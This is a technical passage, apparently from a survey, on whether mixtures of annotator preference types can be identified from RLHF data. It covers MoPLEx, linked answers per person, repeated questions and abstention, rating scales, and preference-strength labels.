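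Li and colleagues then tested MoPLEx on two existing datasets. From UltraFeedback, they took rankings of four responses by four criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, and treated each criterion as a type. They kept only examples on which the criteria gave different rankings. MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of the test rankings to the correct criterion. Three methods that fit mixtures to pairs assigned about 27% correctly, and random guessing would give 25%. The other dataset, Persona, has pairwise choices attributed to 12 demographic profiles. MoPLEx reached 57.1% on this dataset, and the other methods reached 18% to 20%.

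The 57.1% accuracy on Persona cannot come from the choices alone if every profile is equally likely to have judged each comparison. A comparison has only two possible answers, so a method that uses only the choices can name at most two of the 12 profiles for it and would be right at most one time in six. The higher accuracy suggests that the prompts or responses contain clues about the profile. The method may have found real groups, but the accuracy is not evidence that it identified them from their preferences.

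In *ablations* on UltraFeedback, the researchers remove one part of the method at a time to show what contributes to its performance. They report only how often the model orders two responses correctly, averaged over the criteria.

| Version | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.0% |
| Exact scores instead of a cheaper approximation | 75.6% |
| Rankings turned into pairs | 71.6% |
| No generated responses | 70.7% |
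| One type instead of four | 65.5% |

In the MoPLEx ablations, using several preference types makes the largest difference. Turning rankings into pairs lowers the score by 3.4 points, but that version still scores 12 points higher than EM-DPO, one of the pairwise mixture methods, so most of MoPLEx's lead over EM-DPO has some other cause. Generated responses add 4.3 points, with standard deviations of two to three points over three training runs. The ablations do not include clustering accuracy, so it is unclear whether the generated responses helped to find the types or only helped each model to rank.

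### Can generated responses identify the types?

Li and colleagues lengthen a ranking by sampling extra responses from the base language model and placing all of them below the responses that people ranked. They argue that text from an untuned model is usually worse than the curated responses. They checked this by scoring the generated responses with a ranking model for each criterion. More than 81% scored below the existing responses, and none reached the top two places.

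The extra responses add no information about people's preferences, because nobody judged them and their position is the same whatever a person prefers. Suppose a generated response D is placed at the bottom of every ranking from populations X and Y in the three-response example. B-C-A becomes B-C-A-D, still with probability 0.228 in both populations, and the probabilities of the other five rankings also match. If people had ranked D themselves, some would have put it above A, B or C, which the automatic placement never does, and the frequencies would have differed slightly between the two populations.

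The fitted model shows the same problem. If the generated responses have total weight $Z$, the probability of a lengthened ranking is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{m}\frac{w_{i_t}}{w_{i_t}+\dots+w_{i_m}+Z}.$$

Every factor gets larger as $Z$ gets smaller, and when $Z$ reaches zero the product is the probability of the original ranking. If each weight can be set freely, the best fit drives the weights of the generated responses to zero. This leaves the original problem unchanged, so two mixtures that fit the data equally well before still do. A language model cannot adjust each weight separately, so the extra responses do affect its training. They train every type's model to give typical base-model text a low score, which may explain the gain in ranking accuracy, but this effect is the same for all types.

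Li and colleagues also give a theorem that $k$ types become identifiable if there are at least $k$ generated responses and each type gives them different scores. The theorem concerns data in which any response, including a generated one, can take the top places. With four original and four generated responses, 1,680 rankings of the top four are possible, but only 24 can occur in the constructed data. The proof relies on how often a generated response comes first, and how often one generated response comes first and another second. Both frequencies are zero in the constructed data. No Plackett-Luce mixture with positive weights could produce such data, so the theorem does not apply to them.

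The theorem is also false as stated, even when people rank the extra responses. For two types, two original responses and two generated ones, it implies that top-two rankings of the four identify the types. The 11/15 and 7/30 populations above are a counterexample if A and D are the generated responses. The weights of A and D differ in every type, as the theorem requires, but the populations' top-two rankings still match. The proof follows the polynomial argument for two types but omits the case where the polynomial is zero everywhere. That happens here because D's weight is a linear function of A's.

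Generated responses could still make short rankings more informative if annotators ranked them along with the originals. They would also need to be good enough to win sometimes, since a response that everyone ranks last reveals no differences between people. For the four criteria in UltraFeedback, strict identifiability would require rankings of at least eight responses, twice as many as the dataset has per prompt.

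## Several answers from the same person

A developer can keep the two-response format but ask each person more than one question and record which answers came from the same person. Two of these *linked* answers, one comparing A with B and the other comparing C with D, are enough to tell the test populations apart. Asking people to choose the best of four responses does not distinguish these populations.

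| One person's two choices | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 50% | 0% |
| A and D | 0% | 50% |
| B and C | 0% | 50% |
| B and D | 50% | 0% |

The pooled answers are the same in both populations, so only the combinations of answers each person gives can distinguish them. Ordinary mistakes leave this difference detectable, but they hide the weak evidence of types in pooled pairs. If everyone misclicks 10% of the time, 41% of people choose both A and C in population 1, compared with 9% in population 2.

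Two linked answers are not enough to identify noisy types in general. In population 1 with misclicks, each type picks its favourite 90% of the time in both comparisons. If instead each type always picked its favourite between A and B, but picked its preferred refusal only 82% of the time, the four combinations in the table would have exactly the same frequencies (41%, 9%, 9% and 41%). Two yes-no answers give only three independent frequencies, but a mixture of two types has five unknowns. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) credits Kruskal with the observation that two answers per person do not determine the types, even if each question has many possible answers.

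### Three yes-no questions

A third question removes the ambiguity for two types. Let the types have shares $w$ and $1-w$, and count a choice of the first response as a "yes". People of type 1 say yes to question $j$ with probability $p_j$, people of type 2 with probability $q_j$, and the difference is $d_j=p_j-q_j$. The derivation's one assumption about behaviour is that, among people of the same type, answers to different questions are independent. Someone's first answer then helps to predict their second only because it is evidence of their type.

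The share of the whole population that says yes to question $j$ is $\bar p_j=wp_j+(1-w)q_j$. Type 1 lies $(1-w)d_j$ above this average and type 2 lies $wd_j$ below it. The covariance between two answers from the same person is therefore

$$C_{ij}=w(1-w)^2d_id_j+(1-w)w^2d_id_j=w(1-w)\,d_id_j .$$

The third central moment, which is the average product of all three deviations from the mean, has an extra factor:

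$$T=w(1-w)(1-2w)\,d_1d_2d_3 .$$

Dividing $T^2$ by the product of the three covariances cancels the differences and leaves an equation in the share alone:

$$\frac{T^2}{C_{12}C_{13}C_{23}}=\frac{(1-2w)^2}{w(1-w)}=\frac1{w(1-w)}-4 .$$

Suppose that type 1 is 30% of the population and says yes to each question 90% of the time, while type 2 says yes 20% of the time, so the types differ by 0.7 on every question. An observer who knows none of this finds that 41% of people say yes to each question, that each covariance is $0.21\times0.49=0.1029$, and that the third moment is $0.21\times0.4\times0.343=0.0288$. The squared third moment divided by the cubed covariance is 0.762, so $w(1-w)=1/4.762=0.21$ and the shares are 0.3 and 0.7. Each squared difference is $0.1029/0.21=0.49$. The third moment is positive, so the smaller type says yes more often. Its rate is $0.41+0.7\times0.7=0.90$, and the other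 type's is $0.41-0.3\times0.7=0.20$.

The covariances alone could not have given this answer. A population split into equal halves, with yes rates of 73% and 9%, has the same averages and covariances, but its third moment is zero. If each person answered only two questions, the two populations would produce identical data, no matter how many such questions were in the pool.

This calculation also solves the mirror example, in which two halves of the population have opposite weights. If the halves choose the more cautious response 95% and 5% of the time, the covariance between two such choices by the same person is about 0.20, compared with zero in a population with no preference. The derivation doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, so people's errors can follow any pattern as long as they are independent.

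The types must differ on all three questions. If $d_3=0$, then the third moment and two of the covariances vanish, and the remaining covariance cannot determine the mixture. Everyone in the test populations prefers an answer to a refusal, so a comparison of A with C would be useless as a third question, and the developer would need another prompt on which people disagree about length. Once the shares and one difference $d_1$ are known, each extra question requires only two answers per person. The developer can ask a new group of people question 1 and the new question, and the covariance of their answers gives the new difference.

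A person's answers can be dependent even when everyone is the same type. Suppose that type likes A, B and C equally, and each person forms a ranking and answers from it. Someone puts A above B and B above C with probability 1/6, but independent answers would give 1/4. The covariance is −0.083, almost as large in magnitude as in the two-type example, and it arises because both answers come from the same ranking. Oh and Shah, in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, say that comparisons read off one Plackett-Luce ranking are effectively independent if the pairs are distinct. This is true when the pairs have no response in common, but not for A against B and B against C. Variation within a type can also make answers dependent. If people differ by degrees in how much they like brevity, each person's answers are correlated, and the formulas above return two types where there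 is a continuum.

### How many answers a larger number of types needs

The number of answers needed from each person to identify $k$ types depends on whether people answer one question repeatedly or several different questions, and on how noisy their answers are.

Repeating one question requires the most answers per person. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that $2k-1$ answers from each person identify any mixture of $k$ types that answer the question differently, and that for every $k$ there is a mixture that $2k-2$ answers cannot identify. For yes-no questions, counting the unknowns gives the same number. The mixture has $2k-1$ unknowns, which are $k$ yes rates and $k-1$ free shares, and $n$ answers give only $n$ independent frequencies because their order carries no information. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*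 (2021) attributes the yes-no result to Teicher (1963).

Questions with more possible answers need fewer repeats. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) shows that $(2k-1)/(j-1)$ repeats are enough for $k$ types if every $j$ of them have linearly independent answer distributions, meaning that none of the $j$ distributions is a weighted sum of the others. With two possible answers, $j$ cannot exceed 2, so ten types need 19 repeats. If people choose the best of four options, $j$ can be 4, and ten types then need only seven. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) shows that three repeats are enough for any number of types if all their distributions are linearly independent. Two are enough under a stronger condition, which holds, for example, if each type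 has an answer that no other type ever gives.

Asking each person the same yes-no question many times is an unreliable way to find many types. *The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem, with Application to Topic Models* (2020) models this as estimating the biases of $k$ kinds of coin from repeated tosses. It cites a proof that, for this to work, the error in the measured moments must shrink exponentially as $k$ grows, even if each coin is tossed several times the minimum number of times. Each person's repeats also cover only one topic. If some people compare A with B ten times and others compare C with D ten times, the test populations still look the same.

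Different questions are more efficient. Allman and colleagues prove that

$$2\lceil\log_2k\rceil+1$$

different yes-no questions generically identify $k$ types, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Their proof uses the theorem about three groups of answers that appeared in the section on rankings. Two of the groups contain $\lceil\log_2k\rceil$ questions each, which is enough for at least $k$ combinations of answers, and the third contains one question. The sum in the theorem is then $k+k+2$, exactly the required $2k+2$. If every question has $c$ possible answers, the logarithm has base $c$, so four types need five yes-no questions but only three choices of the best of four.

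Three types require at least five yes-no questions, although counting unknowns would suggest that four are enough. Four questions provide 15 independent frequencies, and three types have 14 unknowns. But Allman and colleagues describe an example from Goodman in which the distributions that such mixtures can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many mixtures fit the same data. For larger numbers of types, the formula may overestimate the number of questions needed, although Allman and colleagues show that the true minimum also grows in proportion to $\log_2k$.

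The theorem excludes a set of measure zero, which includes mixtures whose types differ on only one of the questions. It also assumes that a type's yes rates can take any values. Bradley-Terry rates for A against B and B against C determine the rate for A against C, so if the questions share responses, every Bradley-Terry mixture could belong to the excluded set. A developer can avoid this by using each response in only one question, for instance by taking every comparison from a different prompt.

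People with fixed rankings need the fewest linked answers. Mao and Wu, in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, prove that

$$\lfloor\log_2k\rfloor+1$$

linked comparisons, rounding down, are both necessary and sufficient. For two types, their method first finds a pair on which the types disagree, such as A and B, and uses it as a signature. Every later question goes to people together with the signature pair. Those who choose A reveal one type's ranking, and those who choose B reveal the other's. The method generalises insertion sort, placing one new response at a time, and the developer chooses each group of comparisons in the light of earlier results. For two types and four responses, it takes at most 11 groups.

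The test populations are the smallest case of a pattern that explains why this number is necessary. The next case adds two responses, E and F, which ask the user a clarifying question, E briefly and F at length. Everybody ranks these two last. Each person now has three preferences about length, one for each kind of response. In one population, each person prefers the long version for either none or two of the three kinds. In the other, each person prefers it for either one or all three. Each population has four equally common types. For any two of the three preferences, each of the four possible combinations is held by 25% of people in both populations, so two linked comparisons cannot distinguish the populations, but three can. Rankings of five responses also fail, because the missing response leaves one of the three preferences unobserved. Mao and Wu show that, in general, where $n$ linked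 comparisons are necessary, so are rankings of $2n$ responses.

| Types | Repeats of one yes-no question | Different yes-no questions | Different comparisons, fixed rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| 16 | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| Covers | Every mixture whose types answer the question differently | Almost every mixture | Every mixture |

### From linked answers to weights, and to individuals

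After estimating how often each type says yes, the developer must still work out what it likes. Oh and Shah combine both steps for Plackett-Luce types. Each person answers a few comparisons drawn at random from a fixed list, and the developer records +1 or −1 for each answer and 0 for comparisons the person did not see. A method called tensor decomposition uses the average products of two and three answers to recover each type's share and its expected answer to every comparison. A second algorithm, RankCentrality, turns each type's expected answers into Plackett-Luce weights.

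The method needs at least three answers per person because it uses products of three answers. The comparisons must also connect all the responses, and the types' lists of expected answers must be linearly independent and clearly different. The mirror example fails linear independence because one type's expected answers are −1 times the other's, yet three linked questions identify it by the calculation above. Adding a comparison on which everyone agrees would restore linear independence. Zhang and colleagues point out that, because of these conditions, Oh and Shah's result does not establish generic identifiability. Oh and Shah's bound on the number of people also applies only when the number of types is well below $n^{2/7}$ for $n$ responses, which is about 3.7 for 100 responses.

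Three answers per person can identify a population's types and still leave individuals in doubt. In the example with yes rates of 90% and 20%, someone who says yes to two of the three questions belongs to type 1 with probability

$$\frac{0.3\times0.243}{0.3\times0.243+0.7\times0.096}=0.52 .$$

The developer knows both types exactly but has almost no idea which one this person belongs to. After nine answers, six yes and three no, the probability that the person belongs to the more likely type is 87%, and after 27 answers in the same proportion it is 99.9%. Personalising responses may therefore take many more answers per person than the identifiability theorems require.

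With enough varied answers from one person, the developer can model that person alone, although Chidambaram and colleagues expect a realistic reward model to need a very large number of answers per person. Where this is feasible, the developer no longer has to make the riskiest assumption, which is how many types there are, and can check whether the individual preferences form groups at all.

### Repeats and the option to abstain

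Repeats have another use that doesn't involve finding types. They separate stable disagreement from noise on a single comparison. Saravanan and colleagues, whose three explanations of a 50-50 split opened the first section, work this out without assuming any particular choice model. In their account, a person facing a comparison favours the first response (+1), favours the second (−1), or has no strict preference (0). The last case covers ties, indecision, refusals to judge and responses that the person finds impossible to compare. Let $m(z)$ be the average of this value for people of type $z$, who may be as numerous and varied as one likes. Three quantities then describe the comparison:

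- $\mu$, the average of $m(z)$ over the population, is the overall direction of preference.
- $\tau$, the variance of $m(z)$ between people, is the persistent disagreement.
- $\alpha$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person has no strict preference at the moment of answering.

If the interface forces a choice, Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference toss a fair coin. The share of pooled answers that favour the first response is then $(1+\mu)/2$, and the other two quantities do not appear in it. They can take any values that satisfy

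$$0\le\alpha\le1-|\mu|,\qquad 0\le\tau\le1-\alpha-\mu^2 .$$

The proof constructs a population for every permitted combination. $\tau$ is zero when everybody is alike, and it reaches its upper limit when each person always favours the first response, always favours the second, or never has a preference. Mixing these two kinds of population gives the values in between.

Take the earlier case in which 70% of answers favour the shorter of two responses, so $\mu=0.4$. The table shows four populations that fit.

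| Population | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the shorter one 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always prefer shorter, 30% always prefer longer | 0.84 | 0 | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer shorter, 60% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.6 | 42% | 30% |
| Everyone prefers shorter 40% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 0 | 0.6 | 42% | 42% |

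When people answer more than once, $\tau$ can be calculated from the last two columns. Two answers coded as +1 and −1 differ with probability $(1-E[YY'])/2$, where $E[YY']$ is the average of their product. For two different people, this average is $\mu^2$. For one person who answers twice, independently given their type, it is the average of $m(z)^2$, which equals $\mu^2+\tau$. The probability of disagreement is therefore higher by $\tau/2$ for two different people than for one person answering twice. In the third population, where $\tau = 0.24$, the difference is 12 percentage points.

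Repeated questions cannot separate the first population from the fourth, because a person who wavers between two real preferences and a person who clicks at random behave alike. An option to abstain does separate them. The share who use it is $\alpha$, and the difference between the shares who choose the first and second responses is $\mu$. Abstention gives no information about $\tau$, so it cannot distinguish the first population from the second. Saravanan and colleagues prove that each addition supplies exactly one of the missing quantities, and that a developer needs both additions to know all three.

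They tested this with three kinds of simulated comparison, each requiring a different action from the developer. Where $\tau$ and $\alpha$ were both 0.02, the developer should average out the noise. Where $\tau$ was 0.35, the developer should personalise, and where $\alpha$ was 0.35, ask a further question. All three kinds had the same set of values for $\mu$. With 512 pooled answers per comparison, a rule that used only those answers did little better than guessing. When the rule also used up to 64 repeats, it could identify when to personalise, but not when to ask a question. With abstentions instead of repeats, it could identify when to ask a question, but not when to personalise. It recovered all three actions reliably only when it used both. The simulated people met every assumption of the theory, so the test confirms that the estimates work with modest amounts of data, but not that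 real annotators behave this way.

The values of $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ for every comparison do not always determine the types. Both test populations have $\mu=0$, $\tau=1$ and $\alpha=0$ for A against B and C against D, and everyone agrees on the other four comparisons. Telling the populations apart requires the same person's answers to different comparisons. Even the types' preferences on a single comparison can't be identified from two repeats. With two types, $\tau$ equals $4w(1-w)d^2$, so a small minority with very different preferences can give the same value as an even split with milder differences.

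The assumption that undecided people choose as if by a fair coin matters too. Suppose they always click the response on the left. Randomising the order of the responses makes these clicks balance out in the pooled data. But if the repeat shows the responses in the same order as before, an undecided person gives the same answer twice, and the developer mistakes the habit for a lasting preference. Drawing a new random order for each repeat solves this. Using the option to abstain requires a further assumption that offering it does not change the other answers, but someone in a hurry may abstain on a comparison they could have judged.

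### Memory and unstable preferences

The obvious objection to repeats is that people remember what they said. If someone copies their first answer with probability $\rho$ and otherwise answers afresh, the measured value of $\tau$ becomes

$$\tau+\rho\,(1-\mu^2-\tau).$$

In the population where everyone picks the shorter response 70% of the time, there is no persistent disagreement, but if people copy half their earlier answers, the developer measures 0.42, half the largest possible value. Copying always raises the estimate, so if memory is the only source of error, a repeat study gives an upper limit on persistent disagreement. Waiting longer before the repeat reduces copying but gives people time to change their minds, which lowers the estimate. Copying is less of a problem with linked answers to different questions, since nobody can copy an answer about A and B onto C and D. People may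 still try to look consistent, for example by choosing the short refusal because they remember choosing the short answer.

A deeper objection is that people may not have stable preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research, beginning with Converse's finding in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. It distinguishes *non-attitudes*, where someone answers without having an opinion, from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

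Their evidence comes from two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, the same person's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. In 44 of these cases the two items were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. The cases show that people's memory of their earlier scores is far from perfect, at least on a long scale, where a score is harder to remember than a click on one of two buttons. The researchers selected these cases because the scores were unstable, so the breakdown doesn't show that most answers are non-attitudes.

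This kind of instability is a reason to collect linked answers. Random answers do not covary with other answers. If 30% of all answers in the three-question example were random clicks, each difference between the types would fall from 0.7 to 0.49 and the covariances would halve, but the calculation would still find two types with the right shares. A developer with pooled answers could not detect the problem. If the same people click at random throughout, however, they form a type of their own, with a yes rate of 50% on every question.

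Unstable answers can also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A mixture fitted to such data could easily contain a "permissive" type made up largely of inconsistent annotators. Demographics, politics and personality did not predict who was inconsistent, so a developer would have to repeat questions to identify these annotators.

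Constructed preferences are harder to deal with, because a person asked again in the same words may construct the same preference. The developer would then mistake a reaction to the wording for persistent disagreement. In PluriHarms, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between prompts with the same meaning but different wording. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. Rewording the repeat would reveal such reactions and make it harder to copy the earlier answer from memory, although it may also change the meaning slightly.

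Consistency checks cannot detect a person who consistently answers a different question from the one the developer intended. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may answer consistently, and linked answers will correctly sort them into two types. Ghafouri and colleagues would fix the instructions in that case rather than personalise the model. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their measure, since $\tau$ includes stable differences in how people read the task.

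A preference can also last for a whole session but not until the next one. Suppose everybody wants short responses on a phone and long ones at a desk, and half of all sessions take place on a phone. Linked answers from a single session would look exactly like population 1, with A and C together half the time and B and D the other half, although every person has the same preferences. If the two comparisons come from separate sessions with independently chosen devices, each of the four combinations occurs 25% of the time. A developer who linked answers only within sessions would store a preferred length for each user, when the model should adapt to the device.

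## Ratings, strength labels and response times

Linked comparisons reveal types because they show which opinions occur together in one person. A rating, on a scale such as 1 to 5, measures how much a person likes a response, whereas a comparison only records which of two responses they like more.

Pooled ratings show the spread of opinion on a response even if each person gives only one rating. If everybody gives it a 3, people agree that it is mediocre. If half give it a 1 and half a 5, the average is still 3 but people are divided. The developer can't tell whether the same people would give it a 1 next week, so the spread alone is not evidence of preference types.

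Single ratings also don't show which opinions go together. Suppose everyone in the test populations scores the four responses 9, 7, 4 and 2 out of 10, from their favorite to their least favorite. In both populations, A and B each receive half nines and half sevens, and C and D each receive half fours and half twos.

Ratings may not reveal even which of two responses the majority prefers. Suppose a third of people would score A 2 and B 1, a third would score A 3 and B 2, and a third would score A 1 and B 3. Two thirds prefer A. If we swap each person's two scores, two thirds prefer B, but each response still receives equal numbers of ones, twos and threes. Pooled comparisons would reveal the majority preference, though not the average score.

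Two ratings from the same person are more informative than one comparison. Comparing A with C can't distinguish the test populations, because everyone prefers A, but the scores for A and C differ between the populations.

| | Type | Score for A | Score for C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A-B-C-D | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Population 1 | B-A-D-C | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Population 2 | A-B-D-C | 9 | 2 | 7 |
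| Population 2 | B-A-C-D | 7 | 4 | 3 |

This works only if people use the scale alike. In population 2, the first type might score its ranking 9, 8, 5 and 4, from best to worst, and the second type 8, 7, 2 and 1. Half the people would then give A and C scores of 9 and 4, and the other half 7 and 2, as in population 1. If the developer asks only about A and C and assumes nothing about how people use the scale, the two scores provide no more information than a single comparison showing that the person prefers A to C.

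### What more levels add

Suppose for now that everyone does use the scale alike and that a person's ratings are independent given their type. The theorem by Allman and colleagues then shows how much a finer scale helps. With three ratings per person and $L$ levels, $k$ types are generically identifiable when

$$3\min(k,L)\ge 2k+2 .$$

For five levels and six types, the left side is $3\times5=15$ and the right side is 14. For seven types, the right side rises to 16, so the guarantee covers at most six types. The guarantee from the previous section requires seven yes-no questions for six types.

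| Levels on the scale | Types covered by three ratings | Yes-no questions that cover as many types |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 14 | 9 |

These numbers are sufficient, but fewer questions may be enough. Three five-level ratings provide $5^3-1=124$ independent frequencies, and nine types have $9\times12+8=116$ unknowns, so comparing these counts does not rule out identifying more than six types. The guarantee also holds if the developer fixes the shares in advance, for example by assuming six equal types. Allman and colleagues prove this separately because mixtures with those exact shares have measure zero among all six-type mixtures, so the general guarantee could hold and still fail for all of them.

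Extra levels help only if people use them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), about 80% of responses scored above 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. If nobody gave a score below 5, the scale would effectively have three levels, and three ratings would cover three types instead of nine.

### Generous and strict raters

The weak point of ratings is the assumption that people use the scale in the same way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one person who scores three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another who scores them 7, 8 and 9. Both people rank the films in the same order, but a mixture model fitted to the raw scores could easily assign the two people to different types.

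Differences in generosity also break the independence assumption. A generous person's scores are all high, so ratings from the same person are correlated even if everyone has the same preferences, and a mixture model fits this correlation by adding types. These false types can hide the real ones. Suppose A is a short answer, B is a long one, and the following four groups are equally common.

| Group | Score for A | Score for B |
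|---|---|---|
| Generous, prefers short answers | 9 | 7 |
| Generous, prefers long answers | 7 | 9 |
| Strict, prefers short answers | 5 | 3 |
| Strict, prefers long answers | 3 | 5 |

A two-type fit that groups people with similar scores will separate generous raters from strict ones, because generosity affects the scores more than the preference about length does. The fitted generous type gives both responses 8 on average, and the strict type gives both 4. Everyone cares about length, but the developer would conclude that nobody does.

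If two fitted types' ratings differ by the same amount on every response, the types are probably generous and strict raters with the same preferences. One type might actually be more satisfied with everything, and no set of ratings can rule that out. The distinction doesn't affect which response to give a user, since both types would choose the same one.

### Correcting for the scale

The simplest correction subtracts each person's average score. In the example above, everyone who prefers short answers then has $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B, so the disagreement over length becomes visible. A stronger correction also divides by the spread of each person's scores, which turns both film raters' scores into $-1$, 0 and 1. But if someone has rated only two responses, dividing by the spread leaves only their order, which is the same information as a single comparison.

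Both corrections can go wrong when people rate different responses, because someone who happened to receive three poor ones will look strict. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, argue that the way people use a scale is usually more complicated than a shift and a stretch, and that each person often gives too few scores to estimate even those. They quote John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful".

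Shared anchor responses avoid the problem of unequal assignments. Everyone rates the same poor and good responses, along with others. If one person gives the anchors 2 and 8 and another gives them 5 and 7, the second person's 6 corresponds to the first person's 5. The anchors must be responses on which people agree. If the good anchor is short, people who dislike short answers will give it a low score, and the correction will wrongly treat their preference as a scoring habit. None of the four responses in the test populations would be a safe anchor, because the types rank each of them differently.

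Another option is to keep only the order of each person's scores. This removes every distortion that preserves the order. It also turns ratings into rankings, so the results for rankings apply. In the test populations, each person would then have to rate all four responses.

Wang and Shah prove that scores can provide useful information beyond their order even when nothing is known about how people use the scale, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. In their basic case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Their rule usually picks the paper with the higher score but sometimes picks the other, less often when the gap between the scores is large. It beats a coin toss no matter how the reviewers use the scale.

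For example, suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The better paper leads by 0.8 if the lenient reviewer gets it and trails by 0.4 if the strict reviewer does. The misleading gap is always smaller than the correct one, because each reviewer scores the better paper higher. With one of the weightings Wang and Shah suggest, the rule is right 54% of the time. This small advantage depends on the reviewers agreeing about which paper is better, and people of different types may not agree.

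Random assignment can help to find types as well. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be one person's scores for the four responses in the test populations. However people use the scale, $(a-b)(c-d)$ is positive for everyone in population 1 and negative for everyone in population 2, as long as nobody gives ties. Its average is

$$E[ac]-E[ad]-E[bc]+E[bd],$$

and each term requires only two scores from the same person. With scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2, the result is $25-23-23+25=4$ in population 1 and $-4$ in population 2. A developer who assigns these four pairs at random can therefore distinguish the populations with two ratings per person and no correction at all. Reducing each pair of scores to its order would throw this information away. The method does require that the score for one response does not depend on which other response the person sees, and people who read two responses together may well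 score them relative to each other.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Ratings are not a simple substitute for comparisons, because the two can give different preferences. Bansal and colleagues tested both in 2023 on responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Annotators scored responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, compared the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. For 500 pairs, the order implied by the human ratings matched the comparison 40.6% of the time. Random answers with the same overall frequencies would match about 33% of the time.

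Ratings and comparisons favored opposite responses in only 14.2% of the pairs. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other did not. Bansal and colleagues also checked a fourth annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side reported a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same measure, agreement between ratings and comparisons is 63%. Much of the conflict between formats could therefore be ordinary disagreement between annotators, and these figures do not show that individuals contradict themselves when the format changes.

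The format may still affect what people pay attention to. In one case that Bansal and colleagues examined, annotators who compared two responses favoured the denser one, while those who rated the responses marked it down for being dense. An earlier analysis of six crowdsourcing experiments, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), found stronger evidence of a difference between formats in more subjective tasks, such as judging advertising taglines.

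The format judges used to evaluate the trained models also affected which one looked better. When human judges compared responses, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When judges rated responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. If ratings and comparisons produce different sets of types, neither set is necessarily correct.

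### Strength labels

A strength label, such as "A is much better than C", measures the gap between two responses, so a person's tendency to rate everything high or low cancels out. In the test populations, the gap between A and C is 5 for everyone in population 1, but 7 for half of population 2 and 3 for the other half. Pooled strength labels can therefore distinguish the populations even if each person answers only once.

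In a linear reward model, exact strength labels would identify the whole mixture. For responses whose attributes differ by $d$, pooled labels give the distribution of $\beta\cdot d$ across people. The Cramér-Wold theorem shows that these distributions, taken over every direction $d$, determine the distribution of $\beta$. Exact labels also resolve the mirror example, because people with weights $\beta$ and $-\beta$ would report large gaps in opposite directions, while people with no preference would report none. The theorem requires exact labels in a common unit, but people differ in what they mean by "much better".

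In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that developers need strength labels even when there is only one set of preferences to learn. Suppose model 1 corrects a dangerous medical error, model 2 improves the style of another answer, and the models are otherwise identical. Someone who cares most about safety prefers model 1, and someone who cares most about style may prefer model 2. Both prefer the safer answer to the medical question and the better-written answer to the other question, so they give the same comparisons. Any training method that uses only these comparisons must choose the wrong model for one of them.

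The theorem assumes that a person always gives the same answer to the same comparison. If people choose less consistently when the options are closer in utility, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the frequency of each choice also carries information about strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone would avoid both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the frequencies would be almost equal even though the stakes are very different. They add that most datasets contain only one answer for each pair, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency.

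Whitfill and Slocum measured preference strength by asking five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The annotators made over 25,000 of these judgements and reported that each took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. Whitfill and Slocum then modified DPO so that the gap in reward between two responses matches the stated payment.

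The most direct test compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so an annotator could say which model they preferred overall. Training with payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In a chatbot trained on the full dataset, both methods favoured the preferred response about equally often on new examples (51.6% and 51.1%). After weighting the examples by the stated payments, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO was better on differences of style (66.7% against 55.6%). This pattern fits the argument that payments direct training towards the differences people consider important.

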